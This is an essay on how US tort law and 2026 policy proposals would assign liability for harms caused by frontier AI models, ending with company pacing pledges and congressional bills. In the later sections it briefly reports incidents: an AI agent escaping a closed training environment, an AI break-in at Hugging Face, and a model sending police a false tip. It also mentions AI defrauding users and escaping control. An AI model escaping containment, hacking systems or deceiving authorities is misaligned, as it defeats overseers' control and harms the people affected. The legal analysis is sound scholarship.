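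The argument that others would have done the same can be used to lower P. If four-fifths of the attackers stopped by the checks would do the same damage with a rival's model, the checks are worth only $1 million, and the developer seems to have been right to skip them. A court might refuse to lower P for this reason, because two careless companies could then each avoid liability by pointing to the other. Juries rarely see the formula. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

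Hand had already dealt with a simpler form of the excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held these owners liable, writing of some precautions that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A developer can still use industry practice as evidence that it behaved reasonably. But if all the leading companies test hacking agents on badly isolated networks, a jury may decide that all of them are careless.

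### When the model is the developer's own

Florida's suit against OpenAI is of this kind. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants a court to stop practices it says endanger the public, and to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the state alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. The suit's ten counts include two of negligence and two under product liability law. The chatbot is known to be OpenAI's, so the dispute is about what the company should have done and whether that would have helped.

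Many legal scholars think negligence suits AI badly. Some prefer strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its activity causes however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that negligence doesn't cover dangerous behaviour that nobody can predict or prevent with current science, because a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have declined to release the model. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could apply the same rule to a model. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer, when sued over its model's misaligned behaviour, had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers had all answered that they took reasonable precautions.

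Strict liability would also make developers pay for the harm their models do, even though they aren't paid for most of the good the models do for people other than buyers. Ramakrishnan worries that developers would then hold back useful abilities, including defensive ones. A jury deciding a negligence claim can weigh those benefits.

Existing negligence law leaves gaps. If a company's AI sales agent cheats a customer out of her savings, she may get nothing, because the law covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and suggests that courts require developers to guard against model behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. He also wants courts to let a victim take her case to a jury if she shows that the model clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of what the developer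 did wrong.

Even then, the harm must result from the careless part of the developer's conduct. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have changed something, for example by leading the developer to delay the release or add a safeguard.

A developer's argument that the criminal would have used another company's model anyway usually fails, because liability is based on the injury that happened, when it happened. An attack that somebody might have carried out a week later with a different model counts as a separate event.

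Courts have a special rule for simultaneous causes that would each have been enough to produce the harm. The classic example is two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, that merge and burn it down. Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each fire as a cause, even though the other would have burned the house down by itself. So if AI agents from two companies attack a hospital at the same moment, and either attack alone would have shut it down, neither company can escape liability by arguing that the other's attack would have been enough. The rule doesn't apply to a third company whose model could have done the same thing but wasn't used.

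Courts can still reduce damages if the harm would have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a New Hampshire bridge, grabbed an electric wire and died of the shock. The court said that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the electric company had deprived him of only a few moments of life. This is the nearest thing in tort law to a replaceability defence, but it is narrow. The boy was already falling, whereas a developer can only guess what a criminal would have done otherwise.

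### When nobody can tell whose model it was

A company that runs its own model can keep records of what people ask it to do. Once the company publishes the weights, a criminal can run the model on a private computer, and the company has no record of that use. Victims are therefore least likely to be able to identify the model when the attackers used open weights, or when the attackers hid the evidence and several models could have been used.

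California's courts have two answers to this problem. The older one is alternative liability, from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired shotguns toward a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell which gun. The court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't fired that shot, and since neither could, both had to pay. It reasoned that both had been careless and that an innocent man would otherwise have gone without compensation.

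This approach would work for AI if there were two suspects and both had been careless. It would work badly with ten, because most of them would be paying for harm they didn't cause. The victim also has to sue everyone who might have caused the harm, which is hard when some of them are in China.

The California Supreme Court faced a larger version of the problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and years later some of their daughters developed cancer. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and few of the daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. The court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company had to pay a fraction of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't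 made the pills her mother took. In a later case the court confirmed that a company owes only its own share, so the victim bears the shares of any companies she can't sue.

Suppose attackers use AI to disrupt clinics over several years, injuring 100 patients, each of whom suffers $1 million in damage. The attackers are never caught, so the patients sue three developers, A, B and C, whose models were all capable of the attacks. C's model has open weights. The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that the same fraction of each model's users attempt such attacks.

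| | A | B | C | Others, not sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all use | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| **Payment by share of use** | **$50 million** | **$30 million** | **$15 million** | **None; patients bear $5 million** |
| Would-be attackers who get past the safeguards | 1% | 4% | 80% | 10% |
| Share of successful misuse | 3.5% | 8.5% | 84.5% | 3.5% |
| **Payment by share of successful misuse** | **$3.5 million** | **$8.5 million** | **$84.5 million** | **None; patients bear $3.5 million** |

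With DES, share of sales was a reasonable guide to share of harm because each company's pill was equally dangerous. Here, dividing damages by sales would make A pay about 14 times too much and C too little. Dividing them by each developer's share of successful misuse would be fairer, but a court would need figures on how often each developer's safeguards fail, and C has no records of who uses its model.

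Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues for applying market-share liability to AI because a few giant companies dominate the industry and their models work in similar ways. Some harms may also appear only after many years, as they did with the drug DES, and Lior gives AI-assisted gene editing as an example. If companies had to pay even when nobody could identify the model that caused the harm, they would have a reason to keep better track of their products. Lior's moral justification is that companies that learn from each other's experience and follow the same safety standards are all partly responsible when a flawed product reaches the market.

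That is close to the first premise of the five-step argument, but Lior draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that each company should pay something because the companies share so much.

Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply market-share liability to anything except DES. They usually ask whether the products were fungible, meaning interchangeable, and many products have failed that test. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the doctrine for lead paint in 1997, partly because the paints contained different lead compounds in different amounts. But a California appeals court accepted it in 1992 for brake pads containing similar amounts of one type of asbestos. The products therefore don't have to be identical, as long as they are about equally dangerous.

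Market-share liability generally requires interchangeable products, and most frontier models, like lead paint, differ too much to qualify. Even models with equal scores, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, can misbehave at very different rates. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but wouldn't qualify either, because their safeguards differ. The doctrine would fit better if a dozen companies hosted copies of one open-weight model and a victim couldn't tell whose copy the attacker had used.

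Dividing liability by market share also works best when there are many separate injuries. Over thousands of DES cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done, but after a single huge attack, nearly every developer that paid would have had no part in it.

### When a competitor steals or distils the model

If a thief takes a model's weights and someone uses the copy to hurt people, the developer will argue that the thief and the attacker are to blame. Courts often accept such arguments. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the makers of fertiliser allegedly used in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim in 1998, holding that the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the deaths.

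A defendant can be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime when the possibility of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), contractors had left a bulldozer unlocked overnight on a hill in San Diego. Some drunken young men started it, couldn't stop it and jumped off. The bulldozer went over the edge, crossed a freeway and ran into a house and a trailer. California courts had not generally held owners liable when a thief took an ordinary car and hit someone, but the state's supreme court ruled that the contractors could be liable because a bulldozer attracts people who don't know how to drive it and does far more damage than a car when they lose control of it.

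Frontier weights look more like the bulldozer than the car. Ramakrishnan counts it as a strength of negligence law that it can cover a failure to secure a model against theft, which product liability probably can't, because the developer never sold the stolen copy. A victim would still have to show that reasonable security would have prevented the theft, which is plausible if an employee walked off with the file on a drive, but much less so if a foreign intelligence agency spent two years getting in.

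Distillation is a weaker basis for liability, because the developer only sold the competitor its model's answers, as it does to all its customers. A court would first have to decide that the developer owed a duty to guard those answers to the people later harmed by the competitor's model. Tighter restrictions would also burden the developer's legitimate customers, which counts against finding a breach.

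The developer would have trouble claiming that it couldn't have foreseen the copying, though. Anthropic has published counts of distillers' exchanges with its models and has warned that its safeguards don't carry over to the copies. Lior argues that when AI causes harm, a victim should have to show only that the company could foresee the general type of danger, not the precise way it came about. Under that approach, Anthropic's reports about distillation would be good evidence against it. This is unfortunate, because there would be less evidence against a company that never looked for distillers.

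Proving causation would be harder. If the victim of an attack with GLM-5.3 sued an American company whose model Zhipu had distilled, the victim would need to show that the model's answers, and not just Zhipu's own research, made a real difference to the capability the attacker used.

A victim might instead accuse the original developer of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else do wrong. The US Supreme Court made such claims difficult in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook because the group had recruited and raised money on their platforms. The court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that terrorists were among their users but had treated them like everyone else, and the law required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

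*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) had the same outcome. Mexico alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for drug cartels. The court had little doubt that some such sales took place and that the makers knew it. But it held, again unanimously, that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers wanted the sales to happen and had acted to bring them about.

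Both cases interpreted federal statutes, so they don't decide what counts as aiding under every state's law, and neither protects a company from an ordinary negligence claim. But they make it very unlikely that Anthropic could be an accomplice to DeepSeek, whose accounts it was trying to close. A developer that gave special help to a reseller it knew was supplying criminals would face a much greater risk of liability.

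### Answering for an imitator's product

The closest precedent for holding a company liable for an imitator's product comes from the drug industry. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), a pregnant woman had taken a generic version of terbutaline, an asthma drug, to prevent premature labour. Her twins were later found to have developmental disorders. Another company made the generic. Novartis had sold the brand-name version, Brethine, until 2001, six years before she took it. The twins alleged that Novartis knew or should have known that the drug could harm a fetus's brain and had failed to warn of this on the label.

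The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same warnings as the brand-name drug, and only the brand-name company can strengthen them on its own initiative. Novartis could therefore foresee that any warning it left off its label would also be missing from the generic's. The justices all agreed that a brand-name company owes a duty to people who take the generic, but split four to three on whether Novartis still owed that duty after selling the brand.

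The decision only partly fits distillation. In both situations, a company creates a product knowing that others will copy it, and someone who never dealt with that company gets hurt. But the decision depended on who controlled the label. Novartis had in effect written the warning on a competitor's product, and the competitor wasn't allowed to improve it. Moonshot and Zhipu are free to add their own safeguards, and OpenAI has no say in what they do.

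The twins also had hardly anyone else to sue. In 2011 the US Supreme Court had ruled that patients can't sue generic makers under state law for inadequate warnings, because federal law determines the content of those warnings. An AI developer that imitates another has no such protection. It may be hard to collect damages from a company in Beijing, but that is a weak reason to make a company in San Francisco pay instead.

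The reasoning applies much better to information that other companies predictably repeat. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights with a report saying the model can't help anyone make a pathogen, although the developer's own tests suggest it can. Other companies build on the model and repeat the claim without testing it themselves. The developer would have done roughly what Novartis allegedly did, although the other companies, unlike the generic makers, would have been free to check the claim.

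Even for drugs, most American courts that have considered this kind of liability have rejected it. Massachusetts allows it only if the brand-name company was reckless. Someone harmed by a distilled model would therefore be asking a court to extend a minority rule to a case that lacks its main justification.

### When a competitor builds independently from a published technique

A developer that only published a method is the least likely to be liable. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the family of a US Navy sailor sued companies whose pumps and valves had been used on his ship with asbestos parts from other manufacturers. The California Supreme Court refused to hold the companies liable for those parts, ruling that foreseeable exposure to the asbestos wasn't enough. A company is generally liable for harm from another's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or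 if it took a substantial part in creating the harmful combination of the two.

Publishing a technique contributes to what others build, but if that were enough for liability, the Google researchers who described the Transformer in 2017 would be liable for nearly every harm language models have caused since. American courts also protect publication. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. Another appeals court made an exception in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), allowing a suit over a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed closely. But the publisher in that case had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals.

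DeepSeek's paper on R1 falls far short of that. Publishing R1's weights is different because the weights are a working product, not just a description of one. If a criminal uses R1 itself to cause harm, DeepSeek is in the position of a developer whose own model was used. If another company trains R1 further and a criminal uses the result, someone has to decide which company made the harmful model.

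### When a model passes through several companies

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would give victims a broad choice of defendants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for American states to adopt. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, so a victim could sue over a defective design without proving negligence. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, all of them would count as manufacturers, including the developer of the base model and any developer whose released weights made the harmful use possible.

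If a court found the model defective, these companies would be jointly and severally liable, along with those that distributed or used it. The victim could collect the full damages from any one of them whose conduct was a legally sufficient cause of the harm, and that company could then recover contributions from the others. Suppose a court assigns 20% of a $100 million loss to the developer of an open-weight base model, 50% to the company that trained it further, and 30% to the business that used it. If the last two are bankrupt, the base model's developer pays the full $100 million. Under market-share liability, it would pay only its own share.

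A developer could escape liability if someone else had substantially altered its model. It would have to prove that the alteration caused the harm and changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Routine further training wouldn't count, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. Developers know that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a developer that publishes weights could hardly ever use this exception when a user has done so.

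The bill is less clear about distillation. It covers the developer of a base model from which the harmful one "was derived", and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a model trained only on another model's answers was derived from it. The bill's list of people in the chain excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote, probably including the author of a published paper. The bill also directs courts to consider how well a developer protected its weights, and it adopts Hand's view in *The T.J. Hooper* that following industry practice doesn't defeat a claim by itself.

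The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁴. For most models, the modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

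That test is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, so doing so would stay far below the threshold, while a company that spent heavily on teaching the model better Portuguese might cross it. The guidelines also concern regulatory duties such as documentation, not who compensates a victim. A company that distils a rival's model into a new one is the new model's provider in any case.

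### The limits of suing afterwards

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best foundation for tort law in this area, but thinks tort law alone is inadequate. One difficulty is that a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. For example, a developer worth $5 billion might be able to spend $100 million to reduce the damage from a possible disaster from $100 billion to $20 billion. Under strict liability, the disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so the precaution would save it nothing. Under negligence, the precaution might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and then it would owe nothing. Ramakrishnan counts this in favour of negligence, but victims of a careful company's disaster would go uncompensated.

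Lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence for future plaintiffs, and perhaps a reason for a jury to award punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and medicines have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators force them to test. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive especially disturbing for AI because the public depends on developers to discover most of the risks.

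Publishing a model's weights can reduce a developer's risk from lawsuits while increasing the danger to everyone else. Without company records of the model's use, victims of an attack may never be able to prove that the attacker used it. Negligence law limits this protection somewhat, since a jury may find the release itself careless if the case gets that far.

For these reasons, Ramakrishnan concludes that governments urgently need to regulate developers before harm occurs, and that officials or neutral experts should check that companies investigate and reduce their risks. Since Congress has not passed such a law, four nonprofits have instead asked a court to act in advance.

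### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They are not seeking damages. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order that would stop each company from developing or deploying AI more capable than its best system on the day of the suit, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable AI on its own.

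The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks some other law or is unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

1. letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
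3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

The plaintiffs begin with accidents that have already happened, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, then turn to the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a statement in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.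 The insurance statement reflects Ramakrishnan's worry about bankruptcy, and it helps explain why the plaintiffs want to prevent the harm rather than only be compensated for it.

Suing all five companies at once avoids the objection that stopping one would only help the others. EconoTimes reports that the plaintiffs blame competition for pushing the companies towards more capable AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their complaint that no other industry gets to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The plaintiffs don't need to prove that any one company's restraint would have made a difference, because the order would bind all five. But it wouldn't bind Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so the companies can still object that stopping them would only help Chinese developers.

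The plaintiffs have some precedent for a joint claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and made them pay towards removing it. The local governments that sued didn't have to show which company's paint was on which wall. But the paint was already a hazard in many houses, while the AI companies would have to stop work because of harms that mostly haven't happened.

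To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, and the California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023. The nonprofits must also identify a law the companies are breaking, or persuade the judge that the conduct is unfair or a nuisance, since no statute outright forbids a company to build superintelligence. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thought the evidence of control problems was substantial but the case for this particular order was much harder to make. He objected that a company can control a system without fully understanding it, as with aircraft and medicines.

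The order would also be awkward to enforce. It would freeze each company at its own level, so Meta could never lawfully catch up with Anthropic. A judge would also have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" when even specialists' measurements have wide margins of error.

As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. But suits against single developers have already had some effect. In September, Florida asked its judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The judge had not yet ruled on the request.

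AI users in Florida and California are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX for the opposite reason, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If the nonprofits won, the companies would be slowing down under a court order, which is much easier to defend than an agreement among competitors.

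## Proposals to make the industry answer together

Two developers can both want to slow down and still race each other. Suppose A and B compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they go at the same pace, each gets half. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Racing also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing, from 10% if both hold back to 25% if one races and 40% if both race. The table shows what each company can expect to earn under these illustrative numbers, with A's figure first.

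| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | $45 billion, $45 billion | $15 billion, $60 billion |
| **A races** | $60 billion, $15 billion | $30 billion, $30 billion |

A can expect $15 billion more if it races, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and expect $30 billion each, although each could expect $45 billion if both held back. Promises don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise. But if a law fined companies more than $15 billion for racing, both would do better by holding back and neither would have to pay the fine, so both should want that law.

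The problem would be easier to solve if racing were more dangerous. Say the chance of catastrophe is 50% if one company races and 60% if both do. Racing alone is then worth only $40 billion, so neither company would want to cheat on a joint slowdown. A would still race if it expected B to, because it would get $20 billion instead of $10 billion. With these numbers, the companies could keep to a slowdown without a fine if each had a reliable way to see what the other was doing.

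The table includes only the companies' own losses. A 10% chance of catastrophe gives each company an expected loss of $5 billion, which it may find acceptable, but the public would bear most of the damage and might want a much lower risk. This is a reason for governments, rather than the companies, to write the common rule.

### Making rivals pay the excess

No company could pay for the worst accidents, which limits what lawsuits can do to prevent them. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

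Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that when a frontier AI company can't pay for all the damage it has caused, the others should cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it is. He took the idea from the state funds through which American insurers jointly pay a bankrupt insurer's claims.

Suppose A's model causes $100 billion of damage and A can pay only $40 billion. Its three rivals, B, C and D, then owe the other $60 billion. The table also shows their average yearly cost under the arrangement if the chance of such a catastrophe at A is 1% a year.

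| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rivals' total riskiness | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Payment after the catastrophe | $30 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion |
| Average cost per year | $300 million | $180 million | $120 million |
| Yearly saving if A halves its risk | $150 million | $90 million | $60 million |

Victims would receive $100 billion instead of $40 billion. B would also save $150 million a year if A halved its risk, so B would have a reason to care how A runs its tests. Friedman expects companies in this position to share safety tools, agree on audits and insure one another, as many large American law firms already do. A company that met higher standards could get more insurance from its peers.

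However, the companies would still have a collective problem, though probably a smaller one than the race. If halving A's risk cost $200 million a year, no rival would pay for it alone. Together the rivals would save $300 million, but they would have to agree on how to split the cost, and each would prefer the other two to pay.

Owners of American nuclear power stations already share liability in a similar way. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a station's own insurance covers the first $500 million of damage from an accident. After that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. They also inspect one another's plants through a joint institute, which is the kind of monitoring Friedman hopes for. But Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, and the industry set up the institute only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The prospect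 of shared payments apparently wasn't enough to make the companies monitor one another until a serious accident had happened.

### Who would pay, and for whom

D would owe $12 billion for A's catastrophe even if D had done nothing wrong. Friedman answers that safer companies would owe less. But he suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of weights in a model and revenue from AI, which mostly measure a company's size. Two companies of equal size would owe the same amount even if weak safeguards made one of them ten times as dangerous. A better formula would count how often safeguards fail, but outsiders can rarely find that out.

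One could still defend the charge, because liability doesn't have to follow blame. The payment could be the price of taking part in a profitable industry that puts others at risk. Friedman's scheme would make a company pay even when it wasn't at fault, and Amodei seems to disagree with that. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care and that "responsibility should be apportioned based on fault".

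A might also become more careless if its rivals shared the bill. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the rivals pay only after A has run out of money, so that A has as much to lose as it does now. But he warns that this could bankrupt a developer that was close to an important advance in safety, and that a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. The rivals could instead start paying once damages passed a fixed sum, and A could repay them over time.

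Someone would have to decide which companies belong to the scheme. A threshold based on computing power might miss close followers such as Moonshot, which use far less of it than the leaders. A formula based on revenue would charge very little to a developer that gives its model away.

Foreign developers are a harder problem, because American courts would struggle to collect money from them. The scheme could make American companies cover the damage from a Chinese model, even though they have no power to inspect the lab that built it. If the scheme excluded foreign models instead, people harmed by those models would get nothing from it.

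The scheme also depends on a court first finding some company liable, as Friedman acknowledges, and a court is least likely to do so when the attacker used an open-weight model. A catastrophe big enough to bankrupt A would also probably frighten investors away from B, C and D just when those companies had to come up with $60 billion.

Mutual inspection could even speed up the race, because an engineer from B who spends a month checking how A trains its models will learn A's methods. Outside inspectors would reduce this danger, and several of the 2026 proposals rely on them.

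### What the companies proposed in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic called for a worldwide agreement to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Marina Favaro, who leads its internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy, warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, known as recursive self-improvement (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Scientific American reported that Anthropic offered few details but cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Anthropic said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down.

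The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine, and that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". But Anthropic could have been sincere and still kept going. In the payoff table, a company can want a joint slowdown and still gain nothing by slowing down alone.

More than 1,300 employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Fist and Khan reported on the blog Noahpinion that it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This was less than many people assumed, since the letter sought the means of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody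 can turn off.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. Their employees had asked for something neither company could provide alone, so supporting it committed the companies to very little.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry had to slow down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought every frontier company should "act as if" that incident "had happened to them", which would give each company work to do without making them all share the blame.

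Amodei's plan had three steps, divided by who could take them. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which he said would need government support. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, who leads Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, almost immediately promised to match Anthropic on evaluators.

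On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't far enough along by then. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, while smaller research projects continued. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company had used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

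Anthropic also began a trial of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety research during the wait. Amodei proposed an industry-wide legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes its two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new capability threshold.

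| | What the company did or promised alone | What it asked of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Access for outside evaluators | The same access at every frontier company; common standards and limits on speed; talks with authoritarian governments |
| OpenAI, September | A pause in training and testing its most capable models; access for outside evaluators | Safety standards shared between countries |
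| Anthropic, 30 November | A delay of at least six weeks; a trial 14-day wait | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days; compulsory testing; power to block unsafe models |
| OpenAI, 30 November | A statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it | Limits on superintelligence, with proof of safeguards at each threshold |

### How much these measures would slow anyone down

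A waiting period limits how quickly one generation of AI can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations in a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

The wait currently sets researchers back by much less than its full length, because they can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make their work 20% faster, they would lose about three days' work by waiting 14 days for it. If it would make them ten times as fast, they would lose 126 days' work at the old speed. Developers therefore give up little by keeping the promise now, but would give up far more in exactly the situation it is for. That is a good feature in a law, but it makes a voluntary promise less reliable.

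The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. The Straits Times read it as a sign of pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic did accept a delay of at least six weeks to one training run, which Amodei called "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic would have to repeat a waiting period after every new frontier model.

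OpenAI paused in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause also followed Florida's request for a court order, so it may not have been entirely voluntary.

OpenAI's principles are harder to assess because they lack numbers. Constantin points out that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But a company could accept both principles without changing its next model.

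OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity has no 100% ceiling, which is an advantage over many benchmarks. But training a model to carry out long tasks can make it much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit based only on perplexity could miss the abilities that worry people most.

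### What Congress could do

If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days, no company would have to trust its rivals to wait voluntarily. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

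The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version in July to spare developers a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

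The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what the companies say they want. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Each company would be liable only for its own models, whereas Friedman's proposal would make rivals pay for one another.

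Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet, so even if the bill passed now, those measures could come too late. The White House has moved faster on safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

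Until there is a law, the companies could agree among themselves, but American competition law is an obstacle. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to withhold better products. AI users have already sued several developers for publicly supporting pacing AI development.

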